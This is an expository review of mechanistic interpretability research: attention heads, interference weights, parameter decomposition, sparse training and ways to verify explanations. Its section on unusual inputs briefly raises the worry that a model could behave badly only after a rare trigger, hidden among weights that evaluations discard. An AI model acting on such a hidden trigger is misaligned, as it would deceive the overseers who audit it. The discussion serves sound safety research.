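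The test should cover both where a head attends and what it writes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, and a measure based only on prefix matching did worse than one that also included what the head copies. Separate weights alone don't prove that there is a second feature. A floppy-ear detector may need different weights for ears on the left and on the right, and we would still say it detects one thing.

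Another test is whether researchers can ablate each behaviour alone. Removing the whole head would not show this because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, it would disrupt all the head's functions at once. Researchers can instead intervene at particular positions, as they did with head 1.4, or remove only part of what the head reads or writes. If one intervention stops head 11.2 from copying nonsense but not from copying meanings, and another does the reverse, the head probably has two mechanisms. If every intervention impairs both kinds of copying to a similar degree, a single mechanism is more likely. Feucht and colleagues ran ablations of this kind, but they compared groups of heads, not parts of one head.

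Self-repair by other heads, such as L10H7, can distort the result of an ablation, and something similar may happen with induction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that some heads' induction scores rose while others' fell in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but that the scores mostly changed in the same direction in a 14-million-parameter one. A small drop in performance after an ablation could therefore mean that the behaviour hardly matters, or that other heads have taken it over.

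The most direct way to test a broader description is to check its predictions on cases it wasn't based on. If the golden retriever neuron detects floppy ears, it should also fire for lop-eared rabbits. If it doesn't, "floppy ears" may be wrong too, even though it fits all the dogs. The description of an induction head as a component that "attends to what followed the most similar earlier passage" passes a modest version of this test, since it predicts that the head will ignore a scrambled repetition.

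A description can also be too broad to rule anything out. "Copies the next thing" would cover everything known about head 11.2, but "thing" is just a name for two behaviours unless we can also state when the head will copy a token and when it will copy a word. Stating that condition in advance, and then confirming it on new text, would be good evidence that the head has one function.

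## Whether an explanation must hold beyond the inputs it was tested on

Olah's golden retriever example comes from a longer debate about which inputs an explanation has to cover. A neuron might respond only to dogs when tested on a collection of pet photographs, but also respond to car doors when tested on a larger collection. Some researchers would accept "dog detector" as a correct account of the neuron on pet photographs, while others would reject it because it doesn't predict the response to car doors.

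The debate began with a claim by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues about transformers with one layer of attention heads and no neurons. They described these models as collections of bigrams, which predict the next token from the current token alone, and skip-trigrams, which also use an earlier token (for example, predicting 4 after 1 if 0 came earlier). They wrote that we can read these rules from the weights without running the model, and then understand the model much as we understand a very large linear regression.

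### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

The researcher who later cited the causal-scrubbing results against Olah raised an objection using a task with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters of a string and has to predict the fourth.

No set of skip-trigrams can do this. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D each add a fixed amount to T's lead over F, written a, b, c and d, and Q always adds q. The four strings then require

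a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the two conditions in the top line gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, and adding the two in the bottom line gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task because of the way heads calculate attention. A head gives each token j that it can see a score sⱼ, and the token's attention weight is

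exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

These weights add up to 1, so a token with a much higher score takes attention away from all the others. When head 1 attends from Q, B has a huge positive score, A and Q have huge negative ones, and C and D have 0. In head 2, the scores of A and B are swapped. Neither head writes anything when it attends to A or B.

| Letters read | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ACQ | attends to C, raises T | attends to A, writes nothing |
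| ADQ | attends to D, raises F | attends to A, writes nothing |
| BCQ | attends to B, writes nothing | attends to C, raises F |
| BDQ | attends to B, writes nothing | attends to D, raises T |

C's score of 0 in head 1 leads to full attention when the string starts with A and to none when it starts with B. If a researcher tested head 1 only on strings that start with A, two skip-trigrams would describe it perfectly: one raises T if C came earlier, and the other raises F if D came earlier. But that description is wrong for every string that starts with B.

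The critic also imagined a more realistic case, in which a head suggests related nouns in news articles but attends to Python keywords in code and writes nothing. Someone who read its weights one pair of tokens at a time would find the rules for nouns, some of which would also seem to apply to words in the code, but would miss that the keywords turn the head off. The critic didn't claim that any real head works like this, only that we shouldn't rule it out without evidence. In an informal check, skip-trigrams described trained one-layer language models fairly well but far from perfectly.

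He concluded from this that we can't expect to understand a model without considering its inputs. The weights develop in response to particular data, and some of them make sense only if we know which tokens occur together. He therefore prefers to explain how a model behaves on a stated distribution. Redwood Research built this approach into causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis on a given dataset.

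### The case for a global account

Olah accepted the counterexample and said he hadn't realised that competition for attention could produce this behaviour. But he doesn't think the counterexample makes skip-trigrams the wrong description. He compares them to proteins, which bind to some molecules more readily than to others. If two proteins compete and one has a much higher binding affinity, it blocks the other. We can still describe each protein by its affinities, as long as we remember that they compete.

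A global account of the proteins is a table of binding affinities, while an account for one distribution is a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is easier to use and shows what normally matters, but it may fail in an unusual mixture of proteins, where the table would still give the right answer.

A description of an attention head can be correct on the tested inputs and still fail on others. Suppose a head gives the start of the text a score of 0, token X a score of 2 and token Y a score of 5. If only the start and X are present, X gets 88 percent of the attention. Adding Y cuts X's share to 5 percent. A researcher whose texts never contain Y could correctly report that the head attends mainly to X, but couldn't predict this drop from that description. A researcher who knew all three scores could predict both cases.

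Olah prefers global accounts because he wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs that differ from the ones researchers tested. An incomplete explanation worries him much less than one that seems complete on a narrow distribution but fails outside it. His example is an early investigation at Anthropic of how language models do arithmetic, in which he looked only at arithmetic expressions and soon found interesting patterns and the beginnings of an explanation. When he went back to the full training data, the explanation no longer held. The components he thought he understood also did other things, which were often their main functions.

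Olah presents this as only a casual investigation and reports no measurements, but it fits the evidence from L12H0, which would look like a pure successor head on lists of days and numbers. Olah suspects that arithmetic does have a neat explanation, but that nobody can find it without first dealing with superposition.

His critic replied that the account of induction heads has the same weakness, since it describes what those heads do where induction is useful but not what else they do. Olah moderately disagreed. He had looked informally at many random examples from the data, and induction seemed to be the main thing most of these heads do. He considers previous-token heads an even clearer case.

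### Narrowing an account to one distribution

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Olah also uses data, and compares studying a neural network to deciphering a compiled operating system without knowing what an operating system is. Watching the system run would help a great deal. He reluctantly accepts some explanations that rely on the whole training distribution, but only with a strong theoretical argument that they will generalise.

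He also thinks we need a distribution to tell useful behaviour from bugs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had found a head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" and writes the same thing in both cases, so it also raises the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". All four rules are equally present in the weights, and we can call two of them mistakes only because we know English.

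Olah therefore suggests starting with a global account and narrowing it afterwards. If we have a table of affinities and know which proteins will be present together, we can work out which will block which. In the example with tokens X and Y, we can drop Y from the table for texts that never contain it. We can't go in the other direction, because we can't learn Y's score from texts without Y. This is a good argument for the global account if we can get one, but it doesn't help if the full table is too large or confusing to read.

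Another researcher in the debate pointed out that some questions concern only one distribution. If we want to know why a model behaves strangely on one narrow kind of prompt, we have to look at that kind of prompt. He added that the answer will probably still have to mention how the model behaves on a broader range of text. For instance, a head that causes an odd answer in a legal document may be doing something useful in most other documents.

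The two also compared studying a large model on a narrow task with training a small model on that task alone. Olah leaned towards the small model because, in a large one, other circuits may overlap with the one under study, and they become active as soon as the inputs change. The other researcher mostly agreed, and doubted that the sentences about John and Mary are very important for how GPT-2 works, since little of its training text resembles them.

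However, a small model may solve the task differently. Researchers have since trained attention-only models from scratch on a symbolic version of the John and Mary task, and a model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. GPT-2 Small uses several classes of heads that pass information from one to the next. The small model is easier to explain in full, but researchers would need to check whether that explanation also applies to GPT-2 Small.

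### The same neuron on different texts

The controlled study *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how much the choice of text can matter. The researchers looked at the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and checked whether they had something in common. Within one dataset, the sentences often seemed to share a single, simple concept, but the concept changed when the researchers tested the same neuron on other datasets. For neuron 221, for example, they compared three datasets.

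"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, where x measures how much a sentence is about sport and y how much it is about illness. In a set of questions from a sports forum, x varies widely and y stays near zero, so the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about sport. In a set of medical abstracts, they are all about illness. The neuron would seem to respond to a single topic in either dataset, but a dataset that contained both kinds of text would show that it responds to both topics.

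The other cause is the geometry of BERT's activations. The researchers saw the same effect when they replaced the neuron with a random direction in activation space. If sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie near each other, and so to resemble each other, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

When the sentences that most activate a neuron all come from one dataset, a shared theme among them is weak evidence that the neuron has one function. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which hold for text in general, from concepts that hold only within a dataset or only among sentences with similar activations. A neuron may still represent a global concept, but researchers can't establish that from a single dataset.

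The obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token. It argues that it may have avoided the illusion because such neurons should do the same thing in any context, and because the prompts for them came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. The paper also left activations below the top range for future work, so it could have missed a second function at moderate activations.

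The account of copy suppression in L10H7 is less vulnerable to this problem because its main result comes from a broad sample of web text. However, it makes no prediction about text unlike anything in the training data.

Interventions can cause a related illusion. In the John and Mary task, researchers replaced a model's activation along a single direction and saw the prediction change considerably. They showed that this change can come from a pathway that is usually dormant and lies outside the circuit for the task, so the change doesn't establish that the direction normally carries the name. Although the inputs were ordinary sentences, the intervention had put the network in a state that such sentences don't produce.

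### Real weights and interference weights

A global account has to come from the weights, because they stay the same for every input. If neurons are mixtures of features, the weights between them are hard to interpret, so researchers prefer to work with the weights between features, called virtual weights. The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is how much one unit of j changes the reading of i through all the matrices between them.

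A July 2025 update from Anthropic describes what such an account of a copying head would look like. When a feature X is active at the token the head attends to, the head activates a feature "say X", which makes the model produce something that triggers X. In a table of the head's virtual weights, with a row for each X and a column for each "say X", the large entries should lie on the diagonal.

Even if researchers found every feature correctly, the features would still share the dimensions between layers because of superposition, so many unrelated features would have virtual weights between them. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues call these interference weights, to distinguish them from real weights, which help the model do what it was trained to do.

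The pentagon from the toy models shows the difference. Suppose its five features are each 0 or 1, their directions have a squared length of 1.45, and every reading has a bias of −0.45. The model's task is to return each feature unchanged, so only the five weights from a feature to itself are real. The virtual weights are the products Wᵢ · Wⱼ:

| Virtual weight | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From a feature to itself | 5 | 1.45 |
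| Between neighbours in the pentagon | 10 | 0.45 |
| Between features two corners apart | 10 | −1.17 |

If one feature is present, its own reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours' readings are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The model makes no errors, and removing any one of the 20 interference weights doesn't change its output, while removing a real weight makes it lose a feature. Yet some interference weights are nearly as large as the real ones, so we couldn't reliably separate them by size.

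Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the model would have without compression. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if ablating it doesn't raise the model's loss. Both take a lot of computation to apply because the number of virtual weights grows as the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections between a single pair of layers.

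One test of the idea used two toy models that differed only in their random seeds. Each had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 percent of the time. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared two one-layer language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

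In that toy model, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights. In language models the two kinds overlap in size, as they seem to for the base64 feature. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, in which each output depends on a few different inputs and 128 features share 16 dimensions. They also tried ways of finding the real weights that need less compute, such as measuring the average effect of each weight on its target. These were promising for keeping the weights that matter most for the loss, but Olah and colleagues call all of this work preliminary.

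Olah and colleagues argue that we can probably ignore interference weights when we study alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. These weights are essentially noise, and they remain after training because removing them would mean giving up features. A goal or plan that training has built into a model should presumably rely on weights that lower the loss. But they aren't fully convinced by this argument and say it needs serious scrutiny. They think it may be "the pivotal question in whether global mechanistic analysis is possible". If interference weights can be ignored, a global account needs only the real weights, and researchers can look for a way to pick them out. If not, the account must also include an enormous number of connections that follow no rule anyone could state.

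### Interference in a trained language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The example doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, because the weight connects one token to another.

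Turner and colleagues expanded the model into virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave them about 331 million weights. They scored each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how far removing it would change the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

where a lists the amounts the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. For a weight that adds 2 to the score of one token, this is about 0.42 nats if the token has a probability of 30 percent, and 0.0002 nats if it has a probability of 0.01 percent. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it favours a token that everything else in the model makes unlikely. They also measured helpfulness, the rise in loss when they ablate the weight.

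Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the top ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. These results support the idea that most virtual weights can be ignored on ordinary text.

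Identifying interference weights doesn't yet make the model readable. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 percent of the weights. That is around 8 million weights, almost three times as many as the original model's parameters. They conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and they suspect that researchers also need a better set of features.

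### Unusual inputs

Turner and colleagues measured all these effects on text of the same kind as the training data, so their results don't show whether the discarded weights matter on other inputs. The pentagon suggests they could. Suppose features 1 and 3 are present, and feature 2, which lies between them, is absent. The readings for features 1 and 3 are each 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45 = −0.17, which the ReLU sets to zero, while the reading for feature 2 is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. A researcher who kept only the real weights would have predicted a reading of 1 for both features 1 and 3.

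If each feature is present independently on 1 percent of inputs, this pair occurs about once in 10,000 inputs, so the error hardly affects the average loss. But an attacker could produce the pair on purpose. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If that hypothesis is right, an account without these weights would leave out what a researcher needs to predict such failures.

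Language models can contain many weights that have little effect on the tested inputs but could matter on others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. An unusual prompt could activate both features. In the tiny model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" has little effect only because other parts of the model make "utions" unlikely. The same weight would have a much larger effect in a context where they didn't.

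Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. A weight that matters only in situations too rare to appear in that sample could score zero, even if training produced it for those situations. It would then look the same as an unused interference weight. Safety researchers are especially worried about models that behave badly only after a rare trigger, so for them this may be a more serious objection than adversarial examples.

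The loss-based definition therefore makes the global account depend on the data distribution again. The full set of virtual weights holds for every input, but it is too large to read. Researchers can shorten it by removing the weights that don't lower the loss, but the loss is an average over particular data. Olah's critic seems to have been right on this point, although the data may be the entire training set instead of one narrow task. Olah's plan of narrowing a global account still works, as long as researchers keep the full set of weights and restore the discarded ones when they study a new kind of input.

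Evidence from larger models is less direct. Researchers who studied how Llama-2 obeys an instruction not to use a certain word found prompts that make it fail. They took this as a sign that even a behaviour this simple may have no short and complete description. One reader doubted that such prompts show this, and the failures may also have a cause other than interference weights.

A newer method tries to account for the worst case while searching for an explanation. It splits a network's parameters into simple parts and requires the network to behave as before when many of the parts that supposedly don't matter are ablated, including in combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is stricter than requiring a small average loss, but the method doesn't search for the worst inputs. A direct test for interference weights would be to search for inputs on which the full and pruned models disagree,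 then check whether any of the disagreements matter for safety.

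## What a framework would need to settle the question

Searching for worst-case ablations is one of several ways to put claims about components on a firmer footing. To decide whether a neuron has one function or is 25 percent one feature and 75 percent another, a framework would have to supply four things:

- A definition of a feature that doesn't rest on an annotator's judgement, as the survey of heads in GPT-2 Small did.
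- A measure of a feature's share, with a reason for choosing it. In the made-up neuron, feature A's share ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the measure.
- A stated range of inputs on which the claim should hold.
- An account of the remainder that separates a second feature from a poor description or noise.

No existing framework supplies all four. Some researchers build tasks in which they know the features beforehand. Others search for the parts of a trained network, train networks whose parts are easier to separate, or check other people's explanations.

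### Attention heads in a network with known features

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, chooses its training data to avoid the problem of defining features. The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, or factors. To predict the next token, a model has to keep a separate running estimate for each factor, and the researchers can calculate how each new token should change each estimate.

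*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that a model trained on such data will keep each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. One of its tests is whether the factors' dimensions add up. If one factor takes up two dimensions and another takes up three, the two together should take up five.

We might therefore expect each head to handle one factor, but this doesn't have to happen. Only the sum of the heads' outputs has to be right. Suppose a layer has two heads that can see two earlier tokens. For factor A, it has to copy 0.8 of the information at the nearer token and 0.2 of the information at the farther one. For factor B, the proportions are reversed. Here are two ways to do this:

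| Arrangement | Head | Attention to nearer and farther token | Strength of copying A | Strength of copying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both arrangements produce exactly the same output. Head 1 copies only A in the separate arrangement, while in the shared one, 80 percent of its copying strength goes to A and 20 percent to B. These percentages accurately describe how the layer divides its work, but not what it computes.

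The ICML study found this freedom in trained models. Some heads specialised in one factor, some implemented a factor jointly with other heads, and some contributed to several factors. The outcome depended on the statistics of the hidden processes, the number of heads and the course of training. To recover the computation when single heads look confusing, the researchers introduced *effective subspace attention*, which combines where the heads attend with what they copy. In the example, we multiply each head's attention to a token by how strongly the head copies A, then add the results. This gives 0.8 for the nearer token and 0.2 for the farther one in both arrangements.

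A head that looks uninterpretable may therefore belong to a layer that does something simple and exact. This is a serious problem for interpreting heads one at a time, because neither superposition nor a badly chosen list of features explains it here. But the study shows only that heads can mix independent computations, not how many heads in a language model do. Its definition of a feature also comes from the process that generated the data, and nobody knows the corresponding process for ordinary text.

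### How many functions a layer can compute at once

We can ask the same question about neurons by starting from known functions. A ReLU neuron can check whether two true-or-false features are both present by adding them and subtracting 1, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A layer that used one neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons to check all pairs of 1,000 features.

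Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a network can approximately compute the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if only a few features are present at a time. For m features, the number of pairs grows as m², but roughly m^(2/3) neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A simplified construction shows how neurons can share the work. Take 10,000 neurons and connect each of the 1,000 features to each neuron with a probability of 1 in 10. Every connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron a bias of −1. Any two features then have about 100 neurons in common, and we average the activations of these neurons to find out whether both features are present. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present and all others are absent:

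- All the neurons that features 1 and 2 share have an activation of 1, so the average for this pair is 1.
- Of the neurons that features 1 and 3 share, only about a tenth also receive feature 2, so the average for this pair is about 0.1.
- For a pair such as 3 and 4, in which both features are absent, the average is about 0.01.

A threshold of one half gives the right answer for every pair. The false readings grow as more features become active, so the method depends on sparsity.

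Each neuron in this layer has an exact description that holds for every input. It receives about 100 features and fires when at least two are present. But this description doesn't identify any function the layer computes. The neuron helps check about 4,950 pairs of features to see whether both are present, and removing it lowers a correct reading from 1 to about 0.99. A component can therefore be both fully understood and a mixture of functions, though understanding a neuron like this one teaches us almost nothing about the network.

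The theory shows what layers can do, but not that training produces such arrangements in language models. It also starts with a list of functions, so it can't be used to identify which features a trained layer has. It meets the other requirements better, since the inputs have a stated sparsity and the remainder is interference of a known size.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's components in its trained weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into parts, aiming for a split where the network needs only a few parts for any given input.

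The pentagon from the toy models shows what such a split looks like. We can write its two-by-five weight matrix as a sum of five parts, each containing one feature's column of weights and zeros elsewhere. If only one feature is present, the other four parts are multiplied by zero, so we can delete any of them without changing the result. Splitting the matrix by neurons gives only two parts, but at least four of the five features need both.

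The method has since changed considerably. The latest version from the same line of work, VPD, comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each term u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever they leave out. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g_c at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training combines four aims:

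1. The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, with Δ as small as possible.
2. As few subcomponents as possible should be important at each token.
3. The model's output should stay the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by any number between g_c and 1. The researchers choose some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the worst case.
4. Each subcomponent should be simple.

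The search for damaging combinations guards against misleading explanations. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both would seem unimportant in a test that always removes them together, but VPD counts them as important.

A framework needs simplicity as a separate aim because a subcomponent can also be a mixture. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along the direction they read and one when it pointed the opposite way. They therefore added a penalty for frequent use. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 1,530 for one subcomponent used on 200 tokens, but totals about 1,330 for two used on 100 tokens each, so the penalty favors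 separating the two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of simplicity and no reason to think this penalty is the best one.

### What parameter decomposition has found

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that are in superposition, span several dimensions or don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. Earlier work also found induction heads in a toy transformer. Transformers required some changes to the method because a word's importance depends on its context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that the original importance estimator would have to give two occurrences of "bank" the same score, even if only the later one mattered much for the prediction. The paper added a small attention network so the estimate could account for the other tokens.

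Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, covering all 24 apart from those that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them were important at any token. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use, while the dictionaries of the transcoders they tested grew roughly in proportion to the space available. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

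The results for attention fit the ICML study. One head in the second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but the behaviour comes mostly from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with substantial weights in several heads. Removing the interaction between these subcomponents destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens. Someone who studied only the clearest head would have described its behaviour correctly but missed that it was part of a larger mechanism.

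The remainder is a bigger problem. The original model has a prediction error of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without Δ, have an error of 2.72. Randomly ablating the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raises the error to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 raises it to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 percent of its training.

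Ablations chosen to do damage change the predictions more. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such ablations and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary could exploit interference in circuits the model isn't really using. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, so they can't yet say how much of this remainder a correct explanation can leave out.

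The same trade-off affects explanations of single predictions. A graph of 14 subcomponents is enough for the model to close an angle bracket after "< u , v" when everything else is removed, but it fails completely if the other subcomponents can be turned back on in damaging combinations. A graph that takes such combinations into account has 162 subcomponents, though it explains a prediction of the same bracket two tokens earlier, after "< u".

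In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models, using a different objective. Their method, ASPD, ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output. They decomposed all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small, and single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters.

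To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues had a language model pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same part. Guessing would score 0.20. On the matrix from Qwen-3-8B, ASPD scored 0.57 and VPD 0.22. They ran VPD on single matrices, so 0.22 may not be the best VPD can do, but the low score is a reason to doubt that the results from the 67-million-parameter model will carry over easily. ASPD leaves out VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive arbitrary ablations. It also relies on a sparse dictionary of activations, so it probably inherits some of the ambiguity of sparse autoencoders.

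VPD comes closest to a definition that doesn't need an annotator, because it finds parts by testing whether the model can do without them. People or language models still have to interpret each part. VPD also specifies its inputs, which are samples of the training data, but it doesn't define a part's share of a neuron or head. We could calculate that share from the squared weights, for instance, but Bushnaq and colleagues treat weights in several heads as only weak evidence that the heads share a computation until they test what the weights do.

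### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network that has less mixing from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of their models' weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so this constraint encourages the model to use few neurons for each concept.

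The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed one of 20 simple tasks. The remaining circuits had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those from ordinary models with the same prediction error.

One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Only some parts of the circuit kept the same meaning on all the training data.

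A circuit for nested lists provides a stronger test, because Gao and colleagues used the explanation to predict a mistake on new inputs. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far. In a simplified version, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model can tell them apart. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average is only 0.05, which is lower than for the short flat list. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as predicted.

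Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at prediction. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful.

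Some evidence suggests that the findings carry over to ordinary models. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, though possibly for a different reason. In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, using maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and concern one feature at a time, so they don't show that the two models use the same circuits.

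*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but that this was not true of ordinary models. Sparse models may therefore be useful for studying what a monosemantic component looks like, but studying them can't show how mixed a component of GPT-2 is.

Sparse training also leaves the definition of a feature to the researchers, who spent about a day interpreting each circuit and chose tasks that looked simple. When a neuron still mixes features, sparse training provides no way to measure each feature's share. Gao and colleagues replaced each component outside the circuit with its own average value, and they think some form of causal scrubbing is necessary for full confidence.

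### Testing whether an explanation is correct

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues began applying to neural networks in 2021, formally defines when an explanation is correct. An algorithm is a correct abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test for XOR.

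For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two before adding the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the part that supposedly holds the first sum with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Because the test compares individual outputs, it avoids the averaging problem of causal scrubbing.

But several explanations can pass, as they did for XOR. Suppose the network actually stores the three numbers in three separate neurons and adds them all at once. The direction that gives equal weight to the first two neurons holds their sum, and replacing the activation along this direction produces 12, as predicted. Equivalent tests also succeed for the claims that the network first adds the last two numbers, or the first and the last. Causal abstraction can therefore show whether a proposed list of variables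 works, but not whether it is the only one that does, and it doesn't assign shares to the variables.

Compact proofs deal more directly with the remainder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy on a stated distribution. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy but takes too long. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without making the guarantee much weaker.

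*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tested this on one-layer attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are about 16.8 million lists. Suppose we can show from the weights that the head always puts at least 90 percent of its attention on the largest number. Full attention there would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other, and full attention elsewhere would put it at most 30 points behind. Its lead is then at least

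0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

so the model is right on every list, and we didn't have to run it on any of them. If attention elsewhere could put the right answer 100 points behind, the guaranteed lead would be −1. The proof would fail, even if no actual list made the model fail.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, and suggest grading an explanation by the strength of the guarantee. This would be a more meaningful score than an average share of an ablation effect, because the guarantee covers the worst case on every input in the stated range. But the method needs an existing explanation to start from, so it doesn't define features or measure their shares. The proofs also led to no new insights about how the model works, and the researchers couldn't make the part about what the head copies much shorter.

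Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to be errors with no structure for the explanation to describe. A proof has to assume that all such errors push in the wrong direction at once, and its allowances for them accumulate from step to step. If 100 errors can each reduce the lead by 1 point, the proof must allow for a loss of 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to help or harm, they will typically change the lead by only about 10. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens. That would make the method more practical for larger models, but it would give up the guarantee for rare inputs on which the errors do add up.
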